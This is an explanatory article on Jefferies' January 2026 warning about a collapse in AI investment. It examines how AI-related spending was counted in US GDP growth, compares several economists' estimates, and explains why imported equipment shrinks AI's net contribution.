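# The Jefferies warning that a collapse in AI investment could hurt the US economy

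## What Jefferies said in January 2026

On 9 January 2026 the Indian news agency ANI reported a warning from the American investment bank Jefferies that a sudden collapse in artificial intelligence (AI) investment could leave the United States economy vulnerable. Jefferies based the warning on its calculation, from the national accounts, that AI-related investment supplied 44% of the growth in US output over the first three quarters of 2025, more than anything else except household consumption. In the only sentence ANI quoted at any length, Jefferies wrote that "the macro vulnerability to a sudden collapse in AI capex is clear". Jefferies wrote the note for clients, and the wider public knows it mainly through ANI's story, which Editorji ran unchanged as *AI investment collapse could make US economy vulnerable*.

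### How AI spending enters GDP

Capex, short for capital expenditure, is what a company spends on things it will use for years, rather than on running costs such as wages and electricity. AI capex is spending on long-lived assets for AI, mainly data centres and the servers, chips, power equipment and software inside them. A large share of it comes from the hyperscalers, the few companies that run data centres on the largest scale, chiefly Amazon, Microsoft, Alphabet (Google's parent) and Meta.

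These purchases count towards growth because of the way statisticians add up gross domestic product (GDP), the value of what a country produces. They sum the spending on it:

GDP = consumption + investment + government spending + exports − imports

The national accounts count a new data centre in Virginia and the servers in it as investment. *Artificial Intelligence and the US Economy* (2026), a paper by Bank of Italy economists, gives data centres a crucial role in its account of how these statistics capture the AI wave. Statisticians subtract imports when they calculate GDP because the spending they add up includes goods made abroad. If a company buys a server from abroad, investment and imports both rise by its price and GDP does not change. Jefferies compared AI investment with total growth without subtracting imports, which matters a good deal for a sector that buys so much equipment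 overseas.

"Real" GDP is GDP adjusted for price changes. These are the real figures that ANI took from the Jefferies note, for the first three quarters of 2025:

| | Increase | Annualised growth | Share of GDP increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real GDP | $438 billion | 2.5% | 100% |
| Personal consumption | $268 billion | 2.2% | 61% |
| AI-related fixed investment | $193 billion | 19.8% | 44% |

An annualised rate is how much something would grow in a full year at the same pace. Real GDP grew by roughly 1.9% over the three quarters, which is 2.5% annualised. AI-related investment rose by about 14.5%, or 19.8% annualised.

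The two shares add up to 105% because everything else in the sum (other investment, government spending, and exports minus imports) was slightly negative, at about −$23 billion by subtraction.

The 44% is a share of growth, not of the whole economy. The growth rates in the table imply a real GDP of a little over $23 trillion, so the $193 billion increase was worth about 0.8% of it. If AI investment had stopped growing in 2025 and everything else had stayed the same, the economy would still have grown at an annualised rate of about 1.4% instead of 2.5%, which is sluggish but not a recession. This gives a first sense of scale but is not a forecast of what would happen without the AI boom, because other things would change too. Imports would be lower, for example, and share prices might be as well.

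An actual fall in AI investment would be worse than a levelling off, because investment contributes to growth through the change in spending from one period to the next, not its level. If the hyperscalers spent $480 billion two years in a row, their spending would add nothing to growth in the second year. If they then cut back to $300 billion, they would subtract $180 billion from total spending, before any allowance for imports. In the words ANI quoted, Jefferies was writing about a collapse in investment.

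### From doubts about returns to a bust

The growth figure shows at most that a collapse in AI investment would matter to the US economy. According to ANI's report, the rest of the note dealt with how a collapse might happen.

Jefferies started from a forecast that the four big hyperscalers would spend $480 billion on AI in 2026. It saw their ability to turn that spending into revenue as a key issue for the US stock market at the start of the year. The bank thought investors would probably start to question the returns, or lack of returns, on what it called an arms race by the middle of 2026. It already saw signs of this at the end of 2025, in investors' attention to companies that borrowed to fund AI capex instead of using their cash.

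Trouble would probably start with companies that borrow to build, because they have to keep persuading lenders, while a company that spends its own profits can put up with sceptical shareholders for quite a long time. Analysts at Goldman Sachs were much more relaxed about the boom and expected spending to keep growing, but even they thought that supply bottlenecks or investors' appetite would constrain the hyperscalers sooner than cash flow or balance sheets would. The two banks disagreed more about how likely investors were to lose patience than about whether it would matter if they did.

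Jefferies also said that if AI services earn too little to justify the data centres, companies may have built too many, and investors would begin to worry about whoever had financed the construction and the infrastructure around it. The bank saw similar risks in US energy stocks, which had rallied in 2025 because investors expected data centres to need far more electricity. Open Magazine's *AI Investment Collapse Could Expose US Economy to Shock*, an Indian account based on ANI's, lists lenders, infrastructure investors and utilities among those at risk.

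Jefferies expected AI agents (programs that carry out tasks on a user's behalf) to arrive and perhaps to have significant commercial effects, but pointed out that companies had already made the large investments. It also thought that a bust could sharply cut the cost of inference (running a trained model to answer requests) and so raise demand, much as cheap broadband helped e-commerce after the dotcom crash. It still considered the present cycle more vulnerable, because it put the useful life of AI chips at three to four years, compared with roughly 25 for fibre-optic cable.

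Each step here is plausible, but none follows automatically from the one before. The weakest is probably the step from investors having doubts to companies cancelling projects. Investors who lose faith in a company sell its shares, but its managers decide whether to keep building, and they may continue if they fear losing their whole business to a competitor. Jefferies expected investors to start asking about returns in mid-2026, but ANI's account contains no date for a collapse in spending.

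As far as the press accounts show, Jefferies also did not give a probability for the collapse, its size, or an estimate of the lost GDP. "Vulnerable" could therefore cover both a one-fifth cut in AI capex over two years and a two-thirds cut within six months, which would be very different events for anyone outside the technology industry. Open Magazine used stronger language, calling AI investment a "macro pillar" and the risks of a slowdown "systemic". Neither term appears in ANI's account, and a slowdown is a much weaker trigger than the collapse Jefferies warned about.

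Other forecasters had noticed the same dependence a few weeks earlier. Fortune (2025) reported in December that Oliver Allen of the consultancy Pantheon Macroeconomics had found that US private fixed investment was rising only because of AI, while the rest was falling. Deutsche Bank's analysts called investment in AI-related sectors critical to GDP growth. Allen's finding strengthens the Jefferies argument because growing investment by other companies might have partly offset an AI bust, but those companies were cutting back at the end of 2025.

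### Christopher Wood and the "AI capex arms race"

ANI named no author for the note. Anyone who follows Jefferies would probably guess Christopher Wood, the bank's Hong Kong-based global head of equity strategy. He writes the newsletter *GREED & fear*, which Money Maze Podcast's *Chris Wood* describes as weekly. Wood has a reputation for spotting bubbles. Fortune's *Networking Lunch* (2025), a blurb for a conference session, credits him with flagging the dotcom boom, Japan's credit bubble and the US housing bubble, though a conference blurb is unlikely to mention warnings that proved wrong.

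On 18 November 2025, at a Fortune forum in Kuala Lumpur, Wood warned of an "AI capex arms race". Austin (2025) reports in *Jefferies’ Chris Wood called Japan’s crash and the U.S. housing bubble* that Wood dated the start of the race to 2023, when Microsoft invested in OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT. He said nearly all the profit since then had gone to the sellers of "picks and shovels", such as the chip designer Nvidia, and that it was "completely unclear" who would make money from the capex itself. The hyperscalers, which had once run "asset-light" businesses in separate markets, were becoming "asset-heavy" and competing in the same one. Wood thought they were driven by fear: "They're terrified of being disrupted." He regarded an over-investment bust as close to inevitable but did not claim to know when investors would lose patience. As is normal for a strategist, his portfolio reflected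 this view. He had sold his Nvidia shares because he thought their fivefold gain already reflected extraordinary expectations, and had moved his AI holdings towards China.

Wood's published and spoken comments closely match the January note. On 22 January, in *The Appetite For Memory*, an issue of *GREED & fear*, Wood (2026) defined AI capex as information processing equipment, software and data centre construction, as Jefferies had in the text that ANI saw. He gave the same $480 billion for the four hyperscalers in 2026, citing analysts' consensus, up by a third from $360 billion in 2025. A month later, at a business summit in New Delhi, he went through nearly the same sequence of concerns, from doubts about returns to fears of excess data centres and then concern about whoever was funding them. Rediff's *'India Is A Reverse AI Trade Globally'* (2026) quotes him anticipating the day when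 investors realise they have overspent and "there's a sudden collapse in the capex". These similarities make Wood the likely author, but colleagues at a bank share data and arguments, so the January text is best credited to Jefferies alone.

In the January newsletter, Wood's base case for 2026 was that investors would start to question the lack of returns. He conceded that they were ignoring the problem while capex projections kept rising, and that the cycle could go on for longer. In New Delhi he said the questioning had begun with that quarter's earnings season. If so, it began early, although Wood was judging his own forecast. Projected spending for 2026 still rose, from the $620 billion he cited in New Delhi to about $695 billion by July, according to a Jefferies report covered in Open Magazine's *US AI Boom Risks ‘Massive Capital Destruction’ as China Gains Edge*. The same report gave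 "massive capital destruction" as the most likely long-run outcome for investors.

So AI spending kept accelerating alongside doubts about it for at least half a year. This is evidence against doubt leading quickly to a collapse, but not against it leading slowly to one, because a bigger build-out leaves more spending to cut and more people who have lent against it. By the autumn, Wood himself allowed for a milder outcome. 金融界's *杰富瑞：四大科技巨头2027年资本开支一致预期达1.04万亿美元* (2026), a Chinese summary of a Jefferies note of 5 November, reports his view that the capex race might peak in 2026, or at least enter a mid-cycle correction. By then, analysts' consensus forecast for the four companies' capex in 2027 was $1.04 trillion.

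### Three questions

The warning runs together three claims that can be true or false separately.

1. How much of US growth did AI investment supply? The answer depends on what one counts as AI and on what happens to the figure after subtracting imported equipment.
2. How likely is the spending to stop suddenly, as opposed to levelling off or shrinking over several years? That is mostly a matter of who is paying, with whose money, and under what contracts.
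3. How much damage would a sudden stop do? Lost investment is only part of it, because households own AI shares, lenders hold AI debt, and the central bank can cut interest rates in response.

The 44% figure directly concerns only the first of these. A bust could still hurt badly through share prices and credit even if the figure is much too high. Nor would an exactly right figure show that a bust is coming, since the hyperscalers might keep building.

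## How the 44% figure was calculated

Jefferies' 44% comes from a single division that anyone can repeat with public data. The numbers are in *Gross Domestic Product, 3rd Quarter 2025* (2025), published by the Bureau of Economic Analysis (BEA), the government agency that compiles the US national accounts. BEA released the tables on 23 December 2025, a little over two weeks before the warning, and the bank's figures match them almost exactly. In a footnote, however, BEA advises against this kind of calculation, and its own method gives a share of about 31%.

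### Rebuilding the number

The calculation compares the last quarter of 2024 with the third quarter of 2025. The dollar amounts are annual rates, so an increase of $438 billion means the economy was producing at a rate $438 billion a year higher in the third quarter than at the end of 2024. BEA states the amounts in 2017 dollars to remove the effect of price changes.

| Billions of 2017 dollars, annual rate | Q4 2024 | Q3 2025 | Increase |
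|---|---|---|---|
| Real GDP | 23,587 | 24,025 | 438 |
| Personal consumption | 16,321 | 16,589 | 268 |
| Information-processing equipment | 530 | 628 | 98 |
| Software | 780 | 870 | 90 |

Equipment and software together rose by $188 billion. According to ANI's story, Jefferies also counted data-centre construction, which would account for the other $5 billion of its $193 billion. A data centre's contents cost far more than the building, and Advisor Perspectives (2025) put spending on data-centre construction at only about $41 billion a year in July 2025. Dividing $193 billion by $438 billion gives 44%, and dividing $268 billion by the same total gives 61%.

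The 19.8% annualised growth rate that Jefferies reported also shows how big the category was before the 2025 surge. Three quarters is 0.75 of a year, so:

size at end of 2024 = 193 ÷ (1.198^0.75 − 1) = 193 ÷ 0.145 ≈ $1,330 billion

This fits BEA's $1,310 billion for equipment and software, with a little left over for data centres. Most of that investment has nothing to do with the AI boom. The category includes an insurer's laptops, a supermarket's payroll software and a phone company's switches. Hyperscaler capex was nearing $400 billion a year in September 2025, according to Lisa Shallet of Morgan Stanley Wealth Management, quoted in *Without data centers, GDP growth was 0.1%* (Lichtenberg, 2025). Even if all of that had been spent on equipment and software in the United States, which it was not, it would have made up less than a third of the category. This comparison only illustrates scale,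 because companies other than the hyperscalers buy AI servers too.

The 44% figure measures the increase in the category's spending, so a large amount of existing non-AI spending does not by itself make it wrong. AI may well explain most of the increase, but calling all of it "AI-related" assumes that other spending in the category did not change.

### What the footnote changes

BEA warns against using these 2017-dollar amounts to measure a component's contribution to growth, particularly when its prices move very differently from other prices, as they have for computers and software. By BEA's figures, software was about 9% cheaper at the end of 2024 than in 2017, while prices across GDP were 26% higher. A dollar spent on software therefore counts as $1.10 in 2017 dollars, and an average dollar of GDP counts as 79 cents. Equipment and software made up 4.1% of GDP at the prices people were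 paying, but 5.6% in 2017 dollars.

BEA avoids the problem by weighting each component's growth by its share of spending at current prices. A rough version takes two lines:

- Equipment and software grew by 14.4% over the three quarters and were 4.1% of GDP, so they contributed about 0.59 percentage points.
- GDP grew by 1.86%, and 0.59 is a little under a third of that.

BEA publishes the exact contributions quarter by quarter, as annualised percentage points:

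| | Q1 2025 | Q2 2025 | Q3 2025 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Real GDP growth | −0.6 | 3.8 | 4.3 | 2.5 |
| Personal consumption | 0.42 | 1.68 | 2.39 | 1.50 |
| Information-processing equipment | 0.89 | 0.22 | 0.16 | 0.42 |
| Software | 0.41 | 0.58 | 0.07 | 0.35 |
| Research and development | −0.05 | 0.22 | 0.23 | 0.13 |

Equipment and software contributed 0.78 percentage points of the 2.5% average, or 31%. Data-centre construction would add perhaps another percentage point to that share. Consumption's share barely changes, at 60%, because consumer prices have risen roughly in line with prices in general.

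The same problem is most of the reason Jefferies' two shares sum to 105%. Price-adjusted components do not add up exactly to price-adjusted GDP, so BEA publishes a balancing item, the residual, to close the gap. Subtracting Jefferies' two components from GDP growth leaves −$23 billion for the rest of the economy. That figure includes a −$98 billion change in the residual over these three quarters, so the remaining components together grew by about $75 billion. By the official measure of contributions to growth, they supplied about 9%, mostly because net exports improved.

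Jefferies overstated the share by about two fifths, but this investment was also the largest source of growth after consumption in BEA's figures. Based on those figures, growth without it would have been about 1.7%, rather than the 1.4% that Jefferies' figures imply.

Some of that 0.78 points would probably have happened anyway. In 2024, equipment and software added 0.24 points to GDP growth. If that was their ordinary pace, the extra in 2025 was about 0.5 points, or a fifth of growth. That probably understates AI's share, because companies were already buying plenty of AI servers in 2024 and may have cut other technology spending in 2025 to pay for more of them. The official accounts don't show AI's share. Axios reported that three Federal Reserve Board economists, Paul Soto, Mason Thieu and Jeffrey Allen, wrote in July 2026 that AI has no "dedicated line item" in them.

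### Furman's 92% and the St. Louis Fed's 39%

The most widely quoted number of this kind is much higher than Jefferies'. On 27 September 2025, the Harvard economist Jason Furman posted that information-processing equipment and software were 4% of US GDP but accounted for 92% of its growth in the first half of the year. According to Lichtenberg, Furman estimated that annualised growth would have been 0.1% without them.

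Doing the same division with the 2017-dollar figures in the BEA tables reproduces both of Furman's numbers. GDP rose by $184 billion between the end of 2024 and the second quarter of 2025, and investment in equipment and software rose by $169 billion. The official contributions to GDP growth give a share of 66% and growth of about 0.5% in the rest of the economy, which is still very weak but not quite a standstill.

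The Federal Reserve Bank of St. Louis seems to have used the better method. In *Tracking AI’s Contribution to GDP Growth*, Patro and Rubinton (2026) counted research and development as well as equipment, software and data centres. Gizmodo's *AI Added ‘Basically Zero’ to US Economic Growth Last Year* reports their result as 39% of growth in the third quarter of 2025. The percentage is plausible, but the period must be wrong. In the third quarter, equipment, software and research contributed 0.46 percentage points of the 4.3% growth, or 11%. Over the first nine months, the period given in Patro and Rubinton's abstract, these categories contributed 36% of growth, close to the reported 39% even though this excludes data-centre construction.

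Applying both methods to the same data shows how much each choice matters. Data-centre construction is left out throughout.

| Period in 2025 | What counts as AI-related | Share in 2017 dollars | Share by official contributions |
|---|---|---|---|
| January–June | Equipment and software | 92% | 66% |
| January–September | Equipment and software | 43% | 31% |
| January–September | Equipment, software and research | 48% | 36% |
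| July–September | Equipment and software | 7% | 5% |

Adding research and development raises the share by about five percentage points, but including it is debatable because the category covers drug trials as well as AI laboratories. The choice of period matters far more. Moving the end date from June to September halves the share, although AI-related investment was still rising. The increase in equipment and software went from $169 billion to $188 billion, while the increase in GDP went from $184 billion to $438 billion because consumer spending and exports grew strongly over the summer.

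People also dropped the qualifications on Furman's number when they repeated it. In *Will AI Investments Pay Off?*, an article in the Richmond Fed's magazine, Wells (2026) attributes nearly 92% of growth in the first half of 2025 to "AI investments" and ranks them above consumer spending as a contributor to the economy. But Furman had counted all business software and computing equipment. The ranking was not quite right either, because BEA's data on contributions to growth show that consumption added as much in that half as equipment and software did, and was far ahead one quarter later.

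Even with the better method, the first half of 2025 was unusual. According to Advisor Perspectives, equipment and software made their biggest contribution to growth in decades, roughly matching the dotcom boom of the late 1990s. About 70% of the nine-month rise in equipment came in the first quarter, when imports grew at an annualised 38%, so some buyers may have been stocking up ahead of tariffs.

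### The revised figures, and 2026

In September 2026 BEA opened its estimates for every quarter from the start of 2021 to the start of 2026 to revision (BEA, *Information on 2026 Annual Updates*). The table compares early estimates of annualised growth with the latest ones. The early estimates are first estimates, except those for the first two quarters of 2025, which come from the December tables. The figures come from BEA's releases, including the running list in BEA's *GDP Price Index* (2026), and from a chart of revised data in Brown's *U.S. economy grew at rapid 4.3% pace in third quarter* (2026).

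| Quarter | Early estimate | Latest figure |
|---|---|---|
| Q1 2025 | −0.6% | 0.1% |
| Q2 2025 | 3.8% | 4.0% |
| Q3 2025 | 4.3% | 4.3% or lower |
| Q4 2025 | 1.4% | 0.2% |
| Q1 2026 | 2.0% | 2.5% |
| Q2 2026 | 1.5% | 2.2% |
| Q3 2026 | 3.4% | 4.3% |

The entry for the third quarter of 2025 is an inference. It stood at 4.4% for most of 2026, but *美国三季度GDP增速大幅上修至4.3% AI投资成经济增长核心引擎* (牛, 2026), a Chinese report on the November release, calls the latest 4.3% the fastest growth since the end of 2023. This suggests that the 4.4% figure was revised down.

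The revisions raised average growth in the first half of 2025 from 1.6% to about 2%. If the figures for equipment and software investment had stayed the same, Furman's 92% would drop to about 71%, and the 66% based on official contributions would drop to about 51%. These are rough estimates because BEA also reopened the investment figures for revision. The nine-month share has probably changed less, because lower third-quarter growth would offset part of the higher first-half growth.

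AI-related investment kept growing fast in 2026, with investment in information-processing equipment rising at an annualised 39.9% in the first quarter (Wiseman, 2026, *US economy expanded at solid 2.1% pace in January-March*). The Federal Reserve Board economists estimated that AI spending, including power infrastructure, accounted for about 0.73 percentage points of that quarter's 2.1% growth, or 35%. Axios' *Imports mute AI's boost to GDP* (2026) notes that the contribution would have been larger if imported parts had not reduced it.

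The data needed for the third quarter of 2026 are available but have to be combined. *US economy grows at brisk 3.4% pace in third quarter* (Wiseman, 2026) reports that, in BEA's first estimate, information-processing equipment rose at an annualised 37.4% and software at 9.6%. BEA then raised its estimate of GDP growth from 3.4% to 4.3%, mainly because investment and consumer spending had been stronger than it first thought (*GDP (Second Estimate) and Corporate Profits, 3rd Quarter 2026*, 2026). Software seems to have been a big part of the upward revision. According to 牛, it contributed 8.9 points of the 13.6% growth in intellectual property investment, which implies that software itself grew at around 20%.

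A year earlier, equipment was 2.0% of GDP and software 2.5%. With those weights, equipment added about 0.7 percentage points to growth in the third quarter of 2026 and software just under 0.5. Together they added about 1.1 points, a little over a quarter of growth. The true share may be nearer 30%, because equipment has become a bigger part of the economy since then. Jefferies' method would give about 36%.

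AI-related investment added more to growth in the third quarter of 2026 than its 0.78-point average over the first nine months of 2025, but its share of growth was, if anything, slightly lower. Someone who judged the economy's reliance on AI by that share would conclude that reliance had eased, even though companies spent far more on AI that year.

### From a share of growth to dependence

A share of growth is a poor measure of how much the economy depends on data centres because it varies so much with growth in the rest of the economy. In the first quarter of 2025, equipment and software added 1.3 points to growth while GDP shrank by 0.6%, so they had no meaningful share. With growth revised to 0.1%, the same 1.3 points would be a 1,300% share.

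AI's share of growth tends to be high when other spending is weak. Before the September 2026 revision, growth for 2025 was 2.1%, down from 2.8% in 2024, according to Quartz, so AI investment made up a larger share of a smaller total. BEA's contributions data also show that private fixed investment outside equipment and software subtracted slightly from growth over the first nine months of the year, which supports the Pantheon finding that Fortune reported. That weakness leaves less to cushion an AI bust, but it reflects conditions in housing, factories and offices more than in AI.

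Furman thought the economy would still have grown without the boom. He expected that interest rates and electricity prices would have been lower and that other sectors would have grown more, making up "in very rough terms" perhaps half of what AI had added. On his figures, first-half growth would then have been about 0.8% or 0.9%, instead of 0.1%. Platypus Economics, a newsletter that credits AI-related spending with more than three fifths of growth over five quarters, also says that its figure is an accounting breakdown of growth, not an estimate of what growth would have been without that spending.

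For Jefferies' warning, the more useful numbers are the size of the category and how fast it might change. Equipment and software came to about $1.4 trillion at current prices in the third quarter of 2025, or 4.5% of GDP. Multiplying that weight by a growth rate gives the approximate contribution over a year, before any allowance for imports or knock-on effects:

| Change in equipment and software over a year | Contribution to GDP growth |
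|---|---|
| 20% rise | +0.9 points |
| 10% rise | +0.45 points |
| No change | 0 |
| 10% fall | −0.45 points |
| 20% fall | −0.9 points |

If growth in this spending slows from 20% to 10%, GDP growth falls by almost half a percentage point, even though companies are buying more than ever. Going from a 20% rise one year to a 20% fall the next would lower GDP growth by 1.8 percentage points. Once spending settles at a lower level, it no longer adds to or subtracts from growth, though the economy may stay smaller than it would otherwise have been.

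People who expect the boom to fade often predict this gentler kind of slowdown. Michael Reid, head of US economics at RBC Capital Markets, told Wiseman in June 2026 that the pace of data-centre investment was "not a sustainable path" and that he expected it to lose momentum. Equipment investment was still growing at 37% in the following quarter. The loss of momentum Reid expects would fall near the top of the table, well short of a collapse.

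A 20% fall in the whole category would be drastic, because spending on most ordinary software and equipment would continue as before. It would mean a cut of about $280 billion. That was 70% of what the hyperscalers were spending worldwide in the autumn of 2025, but it is 40% of the $695 billion that Jefferies was citing by July 2026 as their projected capex for the year. The boom has therefore made a cut of that size easier to imagine, regardless of any change in the 44% figure.

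## How much of the spending goes to imports

A $280 billion cut in spending on equipment and software would reduce US output by much less than that, because American companies import most of their AI servers. Economists who subtract imports estimate that AI added between almost nothing and 0.4 percentage points to growth in 2025, or 0.6 with a correction to the official data. Before imports are subtracted, equipment and software contributed 0.78 points over the first nine months of the year.

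### A $100 server

Suppose a company in Ohio buys a $100 server from a factory in Mexico and pays a local electrician $10 to install it.

| | Company buys the server | Company cancels the order |
|---|---|---|
| Investment | +$110 | −$110 |
| Subtraction for imports | −$100 | +$100 |
| US GDP | +$10 | −$10 |

The two entries for the server offset each other, so only the electrician's work adds to GDP. If the company cancels the order, the US economy loses $10 of output, and the Mexican factory and its suppliers lose $100 of sales.

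In a real data centre, imported machines also cost more than local work. According to *Artificial Intelligence and the US Economy*, a modern rack of 72 AI chips costs about $4.5 million to deploy, including the land, building, electrical systems and liquid cooling. The rack itself makes up roughly two-thirds of that. CCIA, a trade association for computer and communications companies, cites a market-research estimate that 78% of data-centre spending in 2024 went on servers, networking and storage. It also cites a World Trade Organization estimate that imports supply 70–90% of such equipment. Together, these estimates imply that $55 to $70 of every $100 spent on a data centre goes to imported computing equipment.

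CCIA was arguing against tariffs on chips, so it had a reason to stress how much the industry imports. But economists at the Federal Reserve Board arrived at a similar figure. *Technology Shocks, the AI Boom, and the U.S. Current Account* (Fiori, Lipa and Nuenninghoff, 2026) compared imports of high-tech equipment with US business investment in it and found that about 90% of the equipment comes from abroad.

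The other $30 to $45 goes mostly to work that must be done on site, such as putting up the building, connecting the power and installing the machines. Some of this money also pays for imported transformers, cooling units and copper. Companies also spend heavily on software, which accounted for more of GDP in late 2025 than all information-processing equipment did. Economists who subtract imported computers don't subtract software spending.

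### Nvidia's missing exports

American companies also design most of the chips inside the imported servers. Nvidia earns very large profits from this work, but most of them are not counted in measured US GDP. Epoch AI's *The Nvidia-sized hole in US GDP statistics* (2026) attributes this to where Nvidia sells its chips.

Nvidia sends its designs to foreign manufacturers such as TSMC in Taiwan, pays them to make the chips, and sells the finished chips to server makers abroad. The server makers then sell complete servers to American data-centre owners. In Epoch AI's hypothetical example, Nvidia pays $10,000 for a chip and sells it for $40,000, and the data-centre owner pays $50,000 for it inside a server. Nvidia has added $30,000, or 60% of the final price. For a $100 server with the same proportions, the entries would look like this:

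| | What the accounts record | What they would record with Nvidia's share as an export |
|---|---|---|
| Investment | +$100 | +$100 |
| Exports | $0 | +$60 |
| Imports | −$100 | −$100 |
| US GDP | $0 | +$60 |

The import price includes Nvidia's $60, so statisticians subtract it. They don't add it back as an export, because the chip did not leave the United States and no foreign buyer paid separately for the design. This problem does not arise when Apple sells a foreign-made iPhone in the United States, because only the price Apple paid the factory counts as an import. Apple adds its markup after the phone enters the country.

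BEA told Epoch AI that customs documents contain no information on goods that a contractor ships from one foreign country to another. International guidelines issued in 2025 call for counting sales of such goods as exports, but the change could take years.

Epoch AI estimated that official figures had understated US growth by about 0.3 percentage points over the previous year, using Nvidia's US operating profit as a stand-in for the missing exports. The approximation is reasonable, but some of that profit comes from chips that went into data centres in other countries, so the 0.3 points are better read as the uncounted contribution of the worldwide AI boom to US growth than as a correction to the effect of US data centres alone.

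Nvidia's profits do appear in gross domestic income, which adds up wages, profits and taxes instead of spending. Gross domestic income should equal GDP, but it was 0.9% lower in early 2026 even with those profits included, so the accounts have other gaps at least as large.

### Estimates for 2025

*Artificial Intelligence and the US Economy*, by Luisa Carpinelli, Filippo Natoli and Marco Taboga of the Bank of Italy, starts from investment in information-processing equipment and software, as Furman did, and subtracts technology imports. This table compares its results with the contributions BEA reports for the same category before imports are subtracted.

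| Percentage points of annualised growth | Q1 2025 | Q2 2025 | Q3 2025 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equipment and software, before imports | 1.3 | 0.8 | 0.2 | 0.8 |
| After subtracting technology imports | 0.3 | 0.6 | 0.2 | 0.4 |

Carpinelli and her colleagues put the net contribution at around 20% of growth over the nine months. Their rounded quarterly figures imply about 15% of the 2.5% average. Either way, imports removed about half of the gross contribution.

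Most of the subtraction comes from the first quarter, when imports of computers and peripherals rose at an annualised 236% and some buyers were trying to import before tariffs took effect. A server that arrives in March and stays in a warehouse until May counts as a first-quarter import, but it may not count as business equipment until the second quarter. Until then it counts as inventory, which is outside the AI category. The average is therefore more reliable than any single quarter.

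Software contributed an average of 0.35 points over the same three quarters, nearly all of the 0.37 left after subtracting imports. Equipment therefore added almost nothing net of its imports. Epoch AI noticed the same offset over a longer period, with investment in computers and net imports of them rising almost in step, both to around $400 billion a year.

Ordinary software spending would mostly continue in a bust, so a collapse in data-centre construction would not directly affect most of the spending that remains after subtracting imports.

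Goldman Sachs's estimate was much lower. Its chief economist, Jan Hatzius, told the Atlantic Council, a Washington think tank, in an interview that AI investment had contributed "basically zero" to US growth in 2025, Gizmodo reported. The interview was probably the event that the Atlantic Council's *AI, supply chains, and trade resets* (2026) dates to 8 January, the day before ANI reported the Jefferies warning. Wilkins, in *Goldman Sachs Researchers Make Startling Claim About AI’s Effects*, quotes Hatzius as explaining that most AI equipment is imported, so a fall in net exports offsets the rise in investment.

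"Basically zero" seems to be a rounded figure. In September 2025, Goldman Sachs economists estimated that AI had added $45 billion to measured GDP between 2022 and 2025, or about 0.1 points a year. A year later, Goldman's *Understanding the Macro Impact of AI* (2026) again put the current net contribution at about 0.1 points.

Goldman is the best-known source of the "zero" estimate, but its September 2025 analysis also contained a higher, less quoted number. *AI has added $160 billion to 'true GDP' since 2022* (Lichtenberg, 2025) describes how Goldman's team started with companies' AI revenues and subtracted price increases, foreign sales of equipment made abroad, and imported inputs. That left $160 billion, or about 0.3 points a year, most of which the team thought was missing from official GDP statistics.

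Morningstar's *5 myths about AI’s economic impact, and what the data actually shows* disputes the zero directly. The investment research firm estimated that AI investment contributed 0.4 points to growth in 2025 as officially measured, and would have contributed 0.6 if BEA had not undermeasured investment in computing equipment. It gave two further reasons why a simple comparison of computer purchases with computer imports misses part of the contribution:

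- Data centres contain a lot besides computers. Power and cooling equipment and the buildings themselves are investment too, and the work of putting up a building is domestic.
- Some spending on AI services counts as investment. When OpenAI rents Amazon's cloud to train a model, for example, the cost enters the accounts as research and development, and if the computers are in Virginia no import offsets it.

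Both points are sound accounting, but they may not explain Goldman's result, because Lichtenberg lists structures, software, and research and development among the channels that Goldman's team examined in September 2025. The firms' results probably differ because they attribute different shares of that spending to AI, and official data cannot show which share is correct.

Other estimates fall between the two. Joseph Politano, an economic analyst quoted in Tom's Hardware's *AI boosted US economy by 'basically zero' in 2025*, calculated that AI investment supplied 0.2 points of 2025's 2.2% growth after subtracting imports. Oliver Allen of Pantheon Macroeconomics told Fortune (2026) that AI-related sectors supplied 0.3 points of the 2.5% average growth over the first three quarters. All the estimates for 2025 that use the official data as they stand are between 0.1 and 0.4 points, except Goldman's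 zero if it is read literally.

### Late 2025 and 2026

The Federal Reserve Board economists whose figure for early 2026 appeared earlier set out their method in an appendix. Soto, Thieu and Allen (2026), in *The AI Buildout and the Economy*, added up the contributions of software, data-centre construction, power facilities, and computers and peripherals. As BEA does, they weighted each component's growth by its share of GDP. They then added net exports of computers, peripherals and parts, which are negative because the US imports far more than it exports. Trade statistics do not separate a student's laptop from a server, so the economists scaled down both imports and exports using a weight:

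weight = capital goods ÷ (capital goods + consumer goods)

If capital goods made up 60% of the two categories combined, a $10 rise in computer imports would reduce AI's contribution by $6. Axios reported the results:

| Percentage points of annualised growth | Q4 2025 | Q1 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| AI-related investment, before imports | 0.75 | 1.18 |
| Net imports of computers and parts | −0.61 | −0.45 |
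| Net contribution | 0.14 | 0.73 |

The 1.18 is the sum of the other two figures for that quarter. Someone looking only at the end of 2025 could have concluded that the AI boom hardly affected US growth, while someone looking only at the next quarter could have concluded that it supplied a third of that growth. Over the two quarters, imports offset 55% of the investment, close to the share in the Bank of Italy figures.

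The weighting probably makes the net contribution too high. In a boom driven by servers, nearly all the additional computer imports are for business, so scaling them down by a general ratio subtracts too little. Soto and his colleagues also subtracted imports of computers and parts but not of semiconductors imported separately. That omission became more important in 2026. Econbrowser's *AI Related Imports Flattens Out, Investment Decelerates* (2026) reports that semiconductor imports jumped in the second quarter while imports of computer equipment dipped. Together they were running at about $730 billion a year. On the other hand, Soto's team left out communications equipment, some of which goes into data centres.

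James Knightley of the Dutch bank ING compared the second quarter of 2026 with the same quarter a year earlier, which smooths out much of the volatility. Knightley, in *How much is AI contributing to US economic growth?*, gives three answers:

| What Knightley counted | Share of growth, Q2 2026 | Average over four quarters |
|---|---|---|
| All information-processing equipment, software and data centres | 50.2% | 46.6% |
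| Computers, peripherals and software only | 44% | 43.3% |
| The narrower measure, minus net imports of computers and chips | 36% | 37% |

The 44% in the middle row matches Jefferies' figure only by coincidence, since it covers a different period and a narrower category. Knightley leaves out medical instruments, photocopiers and other equipment that has little to do with AI. He considers 36% the fairest of the three and rounds it down to about a third, because some of the computers and software have nothing to do with AI. The economy grew a little over 2% that year, so 36% of that growth is about 0.8 percentage points.

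Subtracting imports reduces Knightley's share by only eight percentage points, or less than a fifth, compared with about half in the other two calculations. One likely reason is his adjustment for prices. Chip prices had surged, and he converted imports into real terms with a price index for electronic components. If imports rise by 30% in dollars and prices rise by 20%, real imports grow by about 8%. If prices rise by only 10% instead, real imports grow by about 18%, and the amount to subtract more than doubles. An index that rises faster than the prices of the servers and chips US companies import would make AI's net contribution look too large.

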